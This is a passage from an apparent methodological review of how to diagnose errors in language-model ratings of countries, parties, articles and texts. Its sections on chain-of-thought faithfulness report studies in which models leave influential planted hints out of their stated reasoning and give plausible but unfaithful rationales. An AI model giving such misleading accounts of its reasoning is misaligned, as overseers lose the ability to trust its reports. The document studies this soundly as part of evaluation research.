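Every model did worse on the changed codes, as we would expect if their knowledge was out of date. But there is little sign that newer training data reduced the problem, as it should have if that were the cause. Working back from the rounded percentages, GPT-4o and Llama did about 14 and 19 percentage points worse on changed codes than on unchanged ones. For the three newer models, the difference was between 15 and 20 points. This weakens the idea that the older models failed only because their training data ended too early. It is also evidence that the newer models had not memorised the 2023 codes, since they would then have reproduced changed codes as easily as unchanged ones.

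Out-of-date knowledge could still be part of the explanation, since the newer models' training data may mostly describe these countries as they were before 2023. But the changed codes may simply be difficult. V-Dem estimates a country's position on a continuous scale and then converts it to a level, so a small movement can change the level of a country close to a boundary. Experts and models would both find such a country hard to place, whether or not anything important had happened there.

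The direction of the errors would help separate these explanations. A model that relied on old information would rate codes that had risen too low and codes that had fallen too high. General pessimism would make it rate both too low, and difficulty alone would produce errors in either direction. The overall match rate on the 877 codes combines rises and falls, so it can't distinguish between the three.

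In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of training dates over a longer period. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, regularly surveys people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. For each survey from 2017 to 2025, except 2020, which was missing, the researchers asked seven models to estimate what percentage of respondents had chosen each answer. They ran each model ten times per year and compared its estimates with the published percentages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far two distributions diverge from their midpoint and is zero when they are identical.

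Every model's estimates fitted the surveys poorly in every year, with no visible drop in fit after the training cut-offs. If old data were the main problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in 2021, should have given closer estimates for the earlier surveys than for the later ones. The runs of any one model were very similar to one another, so random variation doesn't explain the poor fit either.

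These results make old data an unlikely main cause, but they don't show that recent information is irrelevant. If a model's estimates for 2018 are already poor for some other reason, a lack of recent information can't make its 2023 estimates much worse. One such reason might be that most training text about security operations describes recommended practice, so the model learns what these centres should do rather than what they do. Giarimpampa and colleagues did notice that the answers tended to resemble generic best practice.

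The researchers also noticed that ratings drifted towards the middle of the scale when they asked models to answer as six real professionals, using details such as job title and sector. They didn't test why. Post-training might have taught the models to be cautious. Guessing near the middle is also a sensible strategy for a forecaster who knows only a person's job title and sector, because it keeps the likely error small. The method may have contributed too, since the researchers took the median of ten runs for each rating, and a median is less often extreme than a single answer.

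### Small parties and a pull towards the centre

The party ratings are similarly ambiguous. In *Ain’t no party like a GPT party*, Foisy, Drouin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the names and countries of 405 parties and asked it to rate each on an economic left-right scale and a social liberal-conservative scale. Judged against the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, its ratings were very accurate overall, but they were better for large, western European and left-leaning parties. Foisy and colleagues think the training data influenced this pattern. This is plausible, since newspapers and encyclopedias write more about large parties in western Europe than about small ones elsewhere.

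The experts may also know less about small parties. Their average would then have a larger standard error, which would tend to widen the gap between model and experts even if the model knew all the parties equally well.

A habit of avoiding extremes could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a model's rating of a party is

rating = c + k(T − c)

where T is the experts' placement, c is the point towards which the model pulls its ratings, and k is a number between 0 and 1. With c = 5 and k = 0.7, a party that experts place at 9 receives 7.8, an error of 1.2. A party at 5.5 receives 5.35, an error of only 0.15. If small parties are more often radical than large ones, the model will do worse on small parties without knowing any less about them.

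The advantage for left-leaning parties could arise in the same way. If c is 4 instead of 5, a party at 8 receives 6.8 and a party at 2 receives 2.6. Both parties are three points from the middle of the scale, but the error is twice as large for the party on the right (1.2 points compared with 0.6).

Thin coverage can lead to the same formula. A model that knows a lot about a party may need no default, so k is close to 1. When it knows little, it may give most of the weight to a typical value, so k is lower. If every party in a sample is small and k is 0.7 for all of them, thin coverage and a general habit of avoiding extremes would produce the same ratings. The model's rating of a large radical party would help distinguish the two causes. Newspapers have written a great deal about France's Rassemblement National, so if thin coverage causes the pull, the model should place that party about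 where the experts do. If the habit causes it, the error should remain.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model's ratings are pulled towards the centre. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) therefore uses five measures to compare model ratings of environmental positions with the Chapel Hill placements of 25 parties. They are the average signed difference, the average absolute difference, the rank correlation, the ratio of the model's spread to the experts' spread, and the share of parties on which the two agree within one standard deviation. In the formula above, the ratio of the spreads is k, while the rank correlation is 1 for any k above zero. A constant offset would leave both at 1 and appear in the signed difference. The measures can therefore distinguish an offset from a pull towards the centre, but they can't show whether the pull comes from post-training or from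 thin coverage.

Any comparison between groups of parties has this weakness if the groups differ in several ways at once. That includes comparing parties the expert survey covers with parties it leaves out.

### Different models, same error

When models from different developers make the same mistake, shared training data are an obvious possible cause. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave 100 multiple-choice questions to five models from different developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, once in English and once in Turkish. Of the 1,000 answers, 23 were wrong. Five questions received more than one wrong answer, and in each case all the wrong answers were the same option.

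Three of those questions had only two wrong answers each, which could have come from one model answering in both languages. The other two had five wrong answers each, so at least three models must have chosen the same wrong option.

One of these two questions asked for the smallest human chromosome. The correct answer is 21, but the models that got it wrong chose 22. Geneticists numbered the chromosomes roughly from largest to smallest, and sequencing later showed that 21 contains less DNA than 22. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues suggest that the older answer is more common in the training data. The correction is much older than these models, so their data probably contained both answers. But a model could also reach the wrong answer without having read it, if it had learned the numbering rule and inferred that the highest-numbered chromosome is the smallest.

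The other question asked for the probability that a woman carries Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Her mother is a carrier, so her chance starts at 1/2, but she has three unaffected sons. The chance that all three sons would be unaffected is 1/8 if she is a carrier and almost 1 if she is not. The updated probability is (1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1), or 1/9. The models that got the question wrong might have learned the same faulty method from the same text. They might also have made the same common mistake independently, if its result matched one of the wrong options.

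If five wrong answers were spread at random over the three wrong options, they would all match only once in 81 times, so random guessing is a poor explanation. But one especially plausible wrong option would be enough to produce the agreement, and the study doesn't estimate how often independent errors would coincide for that reason. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues therefore describe the shared errors as consistent with overlapping training data, and say that their comparison "cannot identify the underlying mechanism".

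The two models' opposite errors on the V-Dem codes are more informative than matching errors, because a cause that pushes both models in the same direction can't be the whole explanation. Matching errors may come from a shared cause or from different causes that led to the same answer.

Another possibility with expert-style ratings is that the models are right when several of them agree with one another against the experts. Nobody can measure a party's true position the way a geneticist can settle which chromosome is smaller by counting base pairs.

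### Cases and interventions that separate the causes

Bayes' theorem shows why more evidence doesn't always help. For two possible causes A and B and a finding E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds of A against B before the finding. If E is equally likely under both causes, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a hundred such findings. But two independent findings that are each three times as likely under A as under B multiply the odds by nine.

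In the party example, ratings of 200 more small parties would measure k more precisely but would not show whether a habit or thin coverage was responsible. Ratings of a few large radical parties could show this, because the two causes predict different ratings for them. Before collecting more ratings, it therefore helps to write down what each remaining cause predicts and drop any test for which the predictions are the same.

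Sometimes no existing case can separate the two explanations. A country's only radical party might also be small, for example. The investigator could then add a factual description of the party to the prompt and ask for the rating again. The new rating should move towards the experts' placement if the model lacked information, but stay too close to the centre if the model avoids extreme numbers regardless of what it knows.

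The intervention must change only what the investigator means to change. A description that calls the party "far right" almost gives the model the rating, and one copied from a hostile newspaper adds a slant as well as facts. Even a neutral description makes the prompt longer and puts more emphasis on the party. Adding an equally long but irrelevant description instead, such as one of the party's offices and membership fees, would show how much of the change in the rating comes from the extra text alone.

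A current description of the party may correct the rating whether the model never learned about the party or its knowledge is ten years out of date. A user who only needs a better rating can add the description without finding out which cause applies. A user who wants to know which other ratings to distrust needs to know the cause, because thin coverage is likely to affect ratings of obscure parties, and outdated knowledge those of any party that has recently changed.

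## Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to look for a cause is to ask the model. If it placed the small party at 7.4, a user can ask why and will usually get a fluent paragraph about the party's views on tax, immigration or regional autonomy. This explanation may suggest a cause worth testing. Its strength as evidence depends on when the model wrote it and whether it mentions what influenced the rating.

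### When the model writes its reasons

The reasons a model writes before its score can influence that score. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested the same models under two conditions. They chose the better of two answers either after writing an explanation or by giving only a verdict. Their verdicts were less consistent without the explanation.

But reasons written before a rating don't always affect it. The model may already be very likely to give a 3 when it starts writing, and the paragraph may simply lead up to that rating. One way to test this is to alter the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work in which researchers cut the chain short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, it probably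 didn't depend on that step.

A rationale written after the rating can't have influenced it. It may still be accurate, because the model can still use the article, but the score is now also in the input and may shape the explanation. If the software allows it, an investigator can change the model's rating from, say, 3 to 4 and ask for the reasons again. If the model defends the 4 just as confidently, that suggests the explanation depends more on the score than on the article.

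Some providers hide a model's chain of thought and show only a summary of it. Only the hidden text could have influenced the rating. The summary may leave out the party's name even if the name came up at length in the hidden reasoning. Even a perfect summary would repeat any misleading account in the original.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that determined the rating, plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and correct if its claims are true. Suppose a model's rationale attributes the 7.4 to the party's opposition to immigration, but the word "National" in the party's name is what raised the rating. If the party does oppose immigration, the rationale is correct and plausible but unfaithful. A rationale that cited the word "National" would be a worse argument for the rating, but it would be faithful and therefore far more useful for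 explaining the error.

(Some evaluation software uses "faithfulness" for a different property. The scores that Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, took from an Amazon service measure whether a response stays within its source text.)

### Planted hints

Testing whether a model's stated reasons are faithful requires knowing what determined its answer, which is usually unknown. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues addressed this by adding a cue to the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, and checking whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. They found that the cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses the same design because a model's full reasoning process may be too complex to establish.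 To find out whether a cue affected the answer, researchers only need to compare the answers with and without it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models, too, often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced their answers, according to the summary by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) in *Faithful or Fabricated?*

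The results depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* describes one study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, though it used only one kind of hint. In another, on 445 logic puzzles, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Because the rate can vary this much within a single model, no general rate of faithfulness applies to a particular rating. It's also unclear which kind of hint a party's name would resemble.

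Tapwal and colleagues brought the method closer to expert-style ratings. They had models compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The judging models saw the summaries with no labels, with the correct labels, with the labels swapped, or with an impressive but meaningless badge. The summaries stayed the same, so neither the verdicts nor the reasons should have changed, but both shifted towards the labels. The researchers separately examined cases where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, because an explanation can change to suit a label even when the verdict doesn't.

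The effect shrank when the judge first had to write notes with quotations from the source, then score from those notes without editing them. Someone collecting journal scores could do the same. The notes would give a better record of what went into the score, although a model that already leans towards 4* might choose quotations that support that rating.

A hint test can prove that a rationale left out something important, but not that the rationale for an ordinary rating is complete, because nobody knows the full list of causes. Success with hints also may not carry over to other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

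### Judging a single rationale

Someone with a wrong rating wants to know whether one particular rationale is faithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two specialists judge more than 1,000 chains of thought, one at a time. Four models had written them in answer to questions on logic, mathematics, general facts and biology. The specialists first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. The table shows their counts, with the percentages worked out from them:

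| Model's answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 52% |

On these figures, about half of the rationales for wrong answers are unfaithful. Unfaithful ones were more common on questions that needed factual knowledge than on logic and mathematics questions. Shen and colleagues think that models make up plausible explanations when they lack the knowledge to answer. If so, rationales are a poor guide on tasks that require recalling facts about obscure parties.

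However, the specialists couldn't see the models' computations, so they looked for visible signs, most often skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer probably has more visible flaws, which could make the 52% too high. But it could also be too low, because the specialists would have passed a smooth explanation that hid the model's reliance on the party's name.

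Shen and colleagues also tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful rationales automatically. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of unfaithful rationales it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Having another language model read the whole chain usually worked best, with an F1 of 65 to 79 (out of 100) for the two small open models but only 42 to 71 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Methods that tampered with the chain generally did worse, but the comparison is slightly biased against them. The labels came from specialists who read the text, and a model that reads the text looks for the same signs. Tampering tests whether the text influenced the answer, which the specialists could not observe.

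Language models also miss gaps in reasoning they read. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted steps from the middle of 450 mathematical solutions in which human graders had approved every step. They then asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average rating was still about 3. A missing cause is harder to spot than a missing step, because an argument can be complete without the cause.

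### ChatGPT's reports on journal articles

In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, Thelwall (2024) compared ChatGPT's written reports with its scores. He graded 51 of his own articles, then gave each one to ChatGPT-4 fifteen times, in separate sessions, with the official REF guidelines. The reports looked like competent reviews. They usually summarised the article, discussed its originality, significance and rigour, and gave a score in the last paragraph.

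Yet 50 of the 51 articles received at least two different scores, and five received 2*, 3* and 4* on different occasions. ChatGPT wrote a new report each time, so the same article could get plausible reports supporting three different grades. In one report Thelwall reproduces, ChatGPT praises an article's large dataset and sound method, then gives it 3* because it may lack transformative theory or entirely new methods. The same could be said of most published research, and the report could have supported a 4* with a slightly different last paragraph.

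The scores did contain some information, since a single round had an average correlation of 0.281 with Thelwall's own grades and the average of fifteen rounds reached 0.509. But in his talk *Using Large Language Models for Research Evaluation in the REF*, Thelwall (2025) described the written evaluations as too imprecise to provide strong evidence for the scores. He added that ChatGPT will write detailed evaluations of papers that don't exist. Specific detail alone is therefore poor evidence that a model drew on the article it was given.

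In one experiment, Thelwall took an article that he would have graded 1.5* and changed two words throughout, so that it compared human surgeons with squirrel surgeons. ChatGPT gave it 4* and praised its "innovative approach" and "rigorous methodology". When asked separately whether squirrels can write academic articles, it said no. ChatGPT's report gave no hint of the problem, but its answer to the separate question showed that it had relevant knowledge it hadn't applied. This was only one article, and a fake one, but it shows that a second question can reveal more than the rationale does.

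Reading many reports together was also more useful than reading one. Thelwall noticed that they mostly repeated the authors' own claims about originality, significance and rigour. This suggests that ChatGPT's scores partly reflect how strongly authors promote their work, which an investigator could test by toning down the claims. Omissions from the reports are harder to interpret. In his later study of REF articles, Thelwall found that none of ChatGPT's reports cited the quality of the author's institution as evidence. The institution may have had no effect on the scores, or the reports may have left out a real influence, as models did in the hint tests.

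### Models with known preferences

These results show what models mention on their own, and a model might do better if asked directly how much each factor mattered. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models preferences that the researchers knew exactly.

They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and +100, for features such as floor area and ceiling height. A chooser always prefers the option with the higher total

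U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where xᵢ is the option's value on feature i and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser, without ever showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The table shows how well the stated weights correlated with the ones the trained models actually used:

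| Model giving the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row covers choosers whose weights the researchers left out of the further training. That training also helped with preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. For 100 new choosers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

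This is the best evidence that asking a model can work. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have reported them accurately by guessing what most people like in a flat. Such guesses would often be right about a model's usual choices, but Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the untrained models' guesses were almost useless. The models also couldn't work out their weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations.

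With an ordinary rating, nobody knows how much weight the model gave to tax policy or immigration. An investigator could estimate the weights from the model's ratings of many invented party descriptions and compare them with the weights the model reports. But the model was trained on many texts about what makes a party right-wing, so its report could match the estimates because it repeats the textbook answer. A weighted sum of five features may also poorly describe how the model rates parties. *WaXup* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to report on themselves, acknowledges that examples with known answers remain scarce for real-world models.

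Even an accurate report doesn't prove that the model observed anything about itself. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on choices might, as a side effect, have taught the models to give the matching descriptions. Something similar happened when *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to begin its replies with arbitrary words. The model could then correctly answer questions about its first word, although nobody had trained it on those questions. How a model arrives at a true report matters for new cases, because a learned description could stay the same while the model's behaviour changed.

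Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models at several stages of training. Early in training, a large Qwen model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can make good choices long before it can describe them, and its accuracy on a rating task doesn't show whether its explanations are accurate. In two smaller models, the final correlation between stated and actual weights was negative, so higher stated weights tended to go with lower actual ones. Atkinson and colleagues also looked for signs that the same parts of the network produced the choices and the reports, but that requires access to the model's parameters.

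Other researchers have trained models on self-knowledge more directly. In *Looking Inward* (2024), training GPT-4o on questions about its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of questions it hadn't trained on. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to describe, among other things, how much particular words in the input affected the output. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than another model did, even a more capable one. The training answers came from existing methods of analysing a model's internals, so a model trained this way would also learn those methods' mistakes.

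These findings may not apply to the commercial model that rated the party. Its developer may not have trained it to report its reasons, and nobody has measured how well it reports them for party ratings. Even a correlation of 0.54 would account for less than a third of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), so a model could easily be wrong about the one factor that caused an error.

### Turning a rationale into a prediction

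An investigator can still test a rationale without knowing the true weights. If the model gave an article 3* because of its small sample, a larger sample should raise the score. The investigator writes this prediction down, increases the sample size in the abstract and asks the model to rate the article again.

Karvonen and colleagues built a system that does this on a large scale. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of computer code and misstated the range of its output in 26 of 30 attempts. Two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min" but didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. If these names had misled Gemma, neutral names should remove the error. With the names changed to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The explanation that the names misled Gemma came from a second model that ran experiments, but the same test works on a model's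 explanation of its own behavior.

A model's explanation should be tested on a prediction that nobody would have made without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess the model's answer to a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it, and credits the explanation only with the improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same comparison with both people and language models as predictors.

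*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces the marks for an essay in a Thai bar exam. Claude 4.6 Opus gave the essay 5.5 and explained that the candidate had reached the right conclusion but hadn't cited Section 1023/1, the exception that decides the case. If this explanation is faithful, citing the section should raise the mark. But any law lecturer who read the essay would expect that too, so a higher mark would be only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. It would be more informative to predict how much the mark will rise, or to predict that it won't change after an edit that should be irrelevant according to the explanation, such as lengthening the introduction.

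The size of the change also matters for diagnosis. Suppose experts gave an article 4*, the model's expected score averages 3.05 over ten runs, and its rationale cites the sample size of 40 patients as a weakness. The investigator changes 40 to 4,000, and the average over ten more runs is 3.07. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10²/10 + 0.10²/10), or about 0.045. The rise of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, and the true effect is unlikely to exceed about 0.11. The sample size therefore explains little of the gap of nearly a whole star. Before dismissing the effect, the investigator should check how much the model's scores usually differ between strong and weak articles. If nearly all its scores fall between 3.0 and 3.2, an effect of 0.11 would be large relative to that range.

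If the prediction succeeds, the factor affects the rating, which is often what a user needs to know. The rationale may still have been a lucky guess, and the result doesn't show which computation or training data produced the rating. If the prediction fails, the rationale was probably wrong about how much that factor mattered, as long as the edit changed only what it was meant to.

The check is weaker for recall tasks. If a model attributes the party's 7.4 to the party's campaign against the European Union, the investigator can tell the model to assume that the party supports the EU. But the new rating then draws on added information and may no longer depend on what produced the original 7.4. Comparing the ratings of real parties that differ mainly on Europe avoids this problem, if enough such parties exist.

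### Experts misreport their reasons too

One objection to this testing is that it holds models to a standard that experts don't meet. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling more than we can know* that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their judgements, and offer plausible theories about them instead. Later studies have had more mixed results. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found between the weights people report and the weights they use is about 0.80, not far above the 0.74 and 0.75 of their trained models.

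An expert's reasons may do little to establish what the rating should be. Two of the Thai examiners noted that the essay never named Section 1023/1, but one called the omission decisive and gave the essay 1, while the other considered the section implicit and gave it 7. Thelwall is unsure whether the imprecision of ChatGPT's evaluations comes from language models or from academic reviewing in general.

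This is a good argument against treating an expert's explanation as proof, and for putting both kinds of explanation to the same tests. It doesn't make a model's explanation more reliable. The similar correlations also come from different conditions, since the 0.74 and 0.75 were for models that had trained on dozens of correct reports about other choosers. Without that training, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.50, and a model giving an ordinary rating is more likely to resemble the untrained ones.

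Institutions that use expert ratings also don't rely only on experts' accounts of their own reasons. Two REF assessors normally scored each piece of work and had to agree on a grade, so one could challenge the other's reasons. Asking one model twice is a poor substitute for a second assessor, because both answers come from the same weights and can share the same mistake. An expert who placed the party at 6.0 can often say which manifesto or news reports they read, and a colleague can look them up. A model can name sources too, but it has no record of which documents shaped its weights, so its claim to have drawn on those sources also needs checking.

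## Changing the input to see what moves the rating

An investigator can test a suspected cause of a rating by changing it in the input and asking the model for the rating again. This is possible whatever reasons the model gives for the rating, and even if the model is closed. Unlike a correlation, this test can show that something in the input affects the rating.

### What a correlation leaves open

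Kousha and Thelwall compared the writing style of 99,277 abstracts with ChatGPT's scores, averaged over three OpenAI models. For 500 clinical medicine articles that Thelwall had graded, words per sentence had a rank correlation of 0.306 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.150 with his grades. For a set of 9,602 clinical articles, the correlations were 0.266 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.039 with departmental averages.

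Long sentences may raise ChatGPT's ratings, but abstracts with long sentences may also differ in content. If large clinical trials took longer sentences to describe, and ChatGPT rated large trials higher than Thelwall did, the same correlations would appear even if style had no effect on ChatGPT's ratings.

Random error in Thelwall's grades may also contribute to the difference. Each grade is one person's judgement, whereas ChatGPT's scores are averages of many runs, and random error in a grade weakens its correlation with everything. For this to explain the whole difference, only about (0.150/0.306)² ≈ 24% of the variation in his grades could be real. That seems low even for a non-specialist, so random error probably explains only part of the difference.

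ChatGPT's scores fell as abstracts got longer in clinical medicine (−0.311) but rose in history (0.218), so a simple preference for longer texts can't fully explain them. Kousha and Thelwall note that medical journals often require structured abstracts and impose strict word limits. Abstract length in that field may therefore reflect the journal's rules more than the writing.

Thelwall and Kurt (2025), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, examined abstract length in 117,650 articles from 26 fields. Longer abstracts tended to get higher scores, mostly because the articles were better (for example, they were more likely to be in high-impact journals) and partly because ChatGPT had more text to analyse. Padding an abstract without improving the research could raise the score only through the second, smaller effect. A correlation between length and score combines both effects, and researchers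 can separate them statistically only as far as they can measure quality.

Kousha and Thelwall did not test cause and effect, but someone could do so by rewriting each abstract in shorter sentences without changing its content and having ChatGPT score both versions.

### Running a paired test

The investigator first chooses a factor and writes down which way it should move the rating. Ideas for factors can come from the model's own rationales, preferably many of them. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had models compare pairs of student essays and give reasons, then grouped the reasons into named features such as vocabulary. Features found this way come from the reasons a model cites, so each one still needs testing.

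The investigator next makes two versions of each input that differ only in that factor, and sends each version several times, in random order and in separate conversations. The order matters because if all the original abstracts went out on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model would look like an effect of the edit.

When a model compares two texts, each version should also appear first as often as second. Arnaudo and colleagues found that the bias towards one position differed in size and even direction between four models, so there is no standard correction to apply afterwards.

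For article i, let dᵢ be the average rating of the edited version minus the average rating of the original. The estimated effect is the mean of dᵢ over all N articles, and its standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. Suppose 50 abstracts score 0.06 higher on average with long sentences than with short ones, and s is 0.14. The standard error is 0.02, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10. If the model overrates articles with long sentences by 0.3 compared with other articles, sentence length accounts for about a fifth of that.

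Explaining a single wrong rating requires dᵢ for that article, and the average over 50 other articles may be a poor estimate of it. More runs of the article's two versions will narrow the estimate of dᵢ, while testing more articles shows whether the effect is general.

This method suits language models better than people, because a model starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one, while a professor will recognise an abstract they graded earlier that day. A model can therefore rate two versions of the same article independently. The article's quality, topic and methods are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference between the ratings.

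The test doesn't show how the model came to use the factor. ChatGPT might favour long sentences because good articles in its training data had them, or because people preferred elaborate replies during post-training, and the paired test would give the same result either way.

### Party labels on identical statements

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, ran a test of this kind with party names. They used material from a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed all signs of the party, and inserted a party at random. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for…". Ten human coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

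Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Meta (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1). Each model labelled every statement five times over, once without a party and once with each of four parties, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise ten times. The table shows how three of the labels changed the models' answers, in percentage points, compared with no label. (The neutral figure for the FPÖ follows from the other two.)

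| Party label | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (far left in the study's terms) | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ (centre left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| FPÖ (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The statements were otherwise identical, so the labels must have caused these changes. The human coders' ratings had changed only in response to the Greens and FPÖ labels, while the models' ratings also changed in response to the SPÖ label and, more weakly, the label of the centre-right ÖVP.

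Comparing versions of the same statement gave stronger evidence of an ÖVP effect than ignoring which statement each answer belonged to. The paired estimate was 2.7 standard errors from zero, while the unpaired estimate was only one.

The effect of a label varied widely around these averages. Labels had little effect on statements that were clearly hostile to immigration, and more on statements that a model had rated neutral. Adding the SPÖ's name turned 18% of GPT-4o's neutral answers positive and none of them negative. An investigator with one suspicious answer should therefore expect a larger label effect if the text is ambiguous.

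The researchers also told the models to ignore the party, but the labels still influenced the answers. Kousha and Thelwall suggest telling ChatGPT to ignore language style as a possible remedy for its apparent tendency to rate complex prose higher. That might work, but the party experiment is a good reason to test it first.

In a second test, Vallejo Vera and Driggers used 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects. The party named in the label made no difference, but adding any party label made GPT-3.5 give more negative answers and GPT-4o give fewer. Someone who compared only "FPÖ" with no label on GPT-3.5 would wrongly attribute the effect to the FPÖ's name in particular, so another party's name is a better control than no label.

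A label can be a good reason to change a rating. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could mean quite different things from the Greens and the FPÖ. To call the label's influence an error, we need a reference, such as ratings by people who saw the same labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o's agreement with such human coders was 0.68 for statements labelled SPÖ but 0.37 for those labelled FPÖ. This suggests that GPT-4o gave the FPÖ label more weight than people did.

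Vallejo Vera and Driggers think this happens because the models learned from their training text which parties appear in which contexts. They accept that they can't confirm this, because nobody outside the companies can realistically go through the training data. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently.

### Errors that come from a missing rule

The instructions are part of the input too, as the terrorism task showed. Denney and DiGiuseppe ran it once with only the names of the attack types and again with the database's codebook. The table shows recall, the share of incidents of each type that the model labelled correctly:

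| Model | Assassinations, names only | Assassinations, codebook | Bombings, names only | Bombings, codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Before rounding, JEV's recall of assassinations rose from 0.285 to 0.542. Much of the improvement probably came from following the codebook's ranking of incident types rather than from understanding the incidents better. The database can record up to three types for one incident, and the ranking decides which is listed first. Assassination ranks first and bombing fifth. The researchers scored the models only on the first type listed.

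Suppose a bomb kills a government minister and the database records the attack as both an assassination and a bombing. A model that has seen only the names of the attack types answers "bombing". This is true and matches one of the types the human coders recorded, but it counts as wrong because the database ranks assassination higher. The model could not have learned the ranking from the description of the attack. Of the 37,709 incidents, 2,709 had more than one recorded type, and for each of these only the top-ranked type counted as correct.

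The missing rules can't explain everything, since JEV still missed 46% of assassinations with the codebook. The human coders used the same codebook, so a model that applied it as they did should have matched them more often on bombings too, but all four models did worse. Denney and DiGiuseppe say the fall is consistent with the ranking, which puts four types above bombing. JEV may have labeled bombings as assassinations too readily when the target was an official.

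Bombings are so common that the lower recall on them mattered a great deal. The recall figures imply that, with the codebook, JEV classified about 770 more assassinations correctly but about 1,450 fewer bombings. Its overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 71.5% to 72.1%, because it improved on the other types. Qwen3.5-9B improved enormously on assassinations, but its overall accuracy fell from 65.4% to 63.6%. An investigator who finds an edit that corrects one wrong answer should also try it on answers that were already right.

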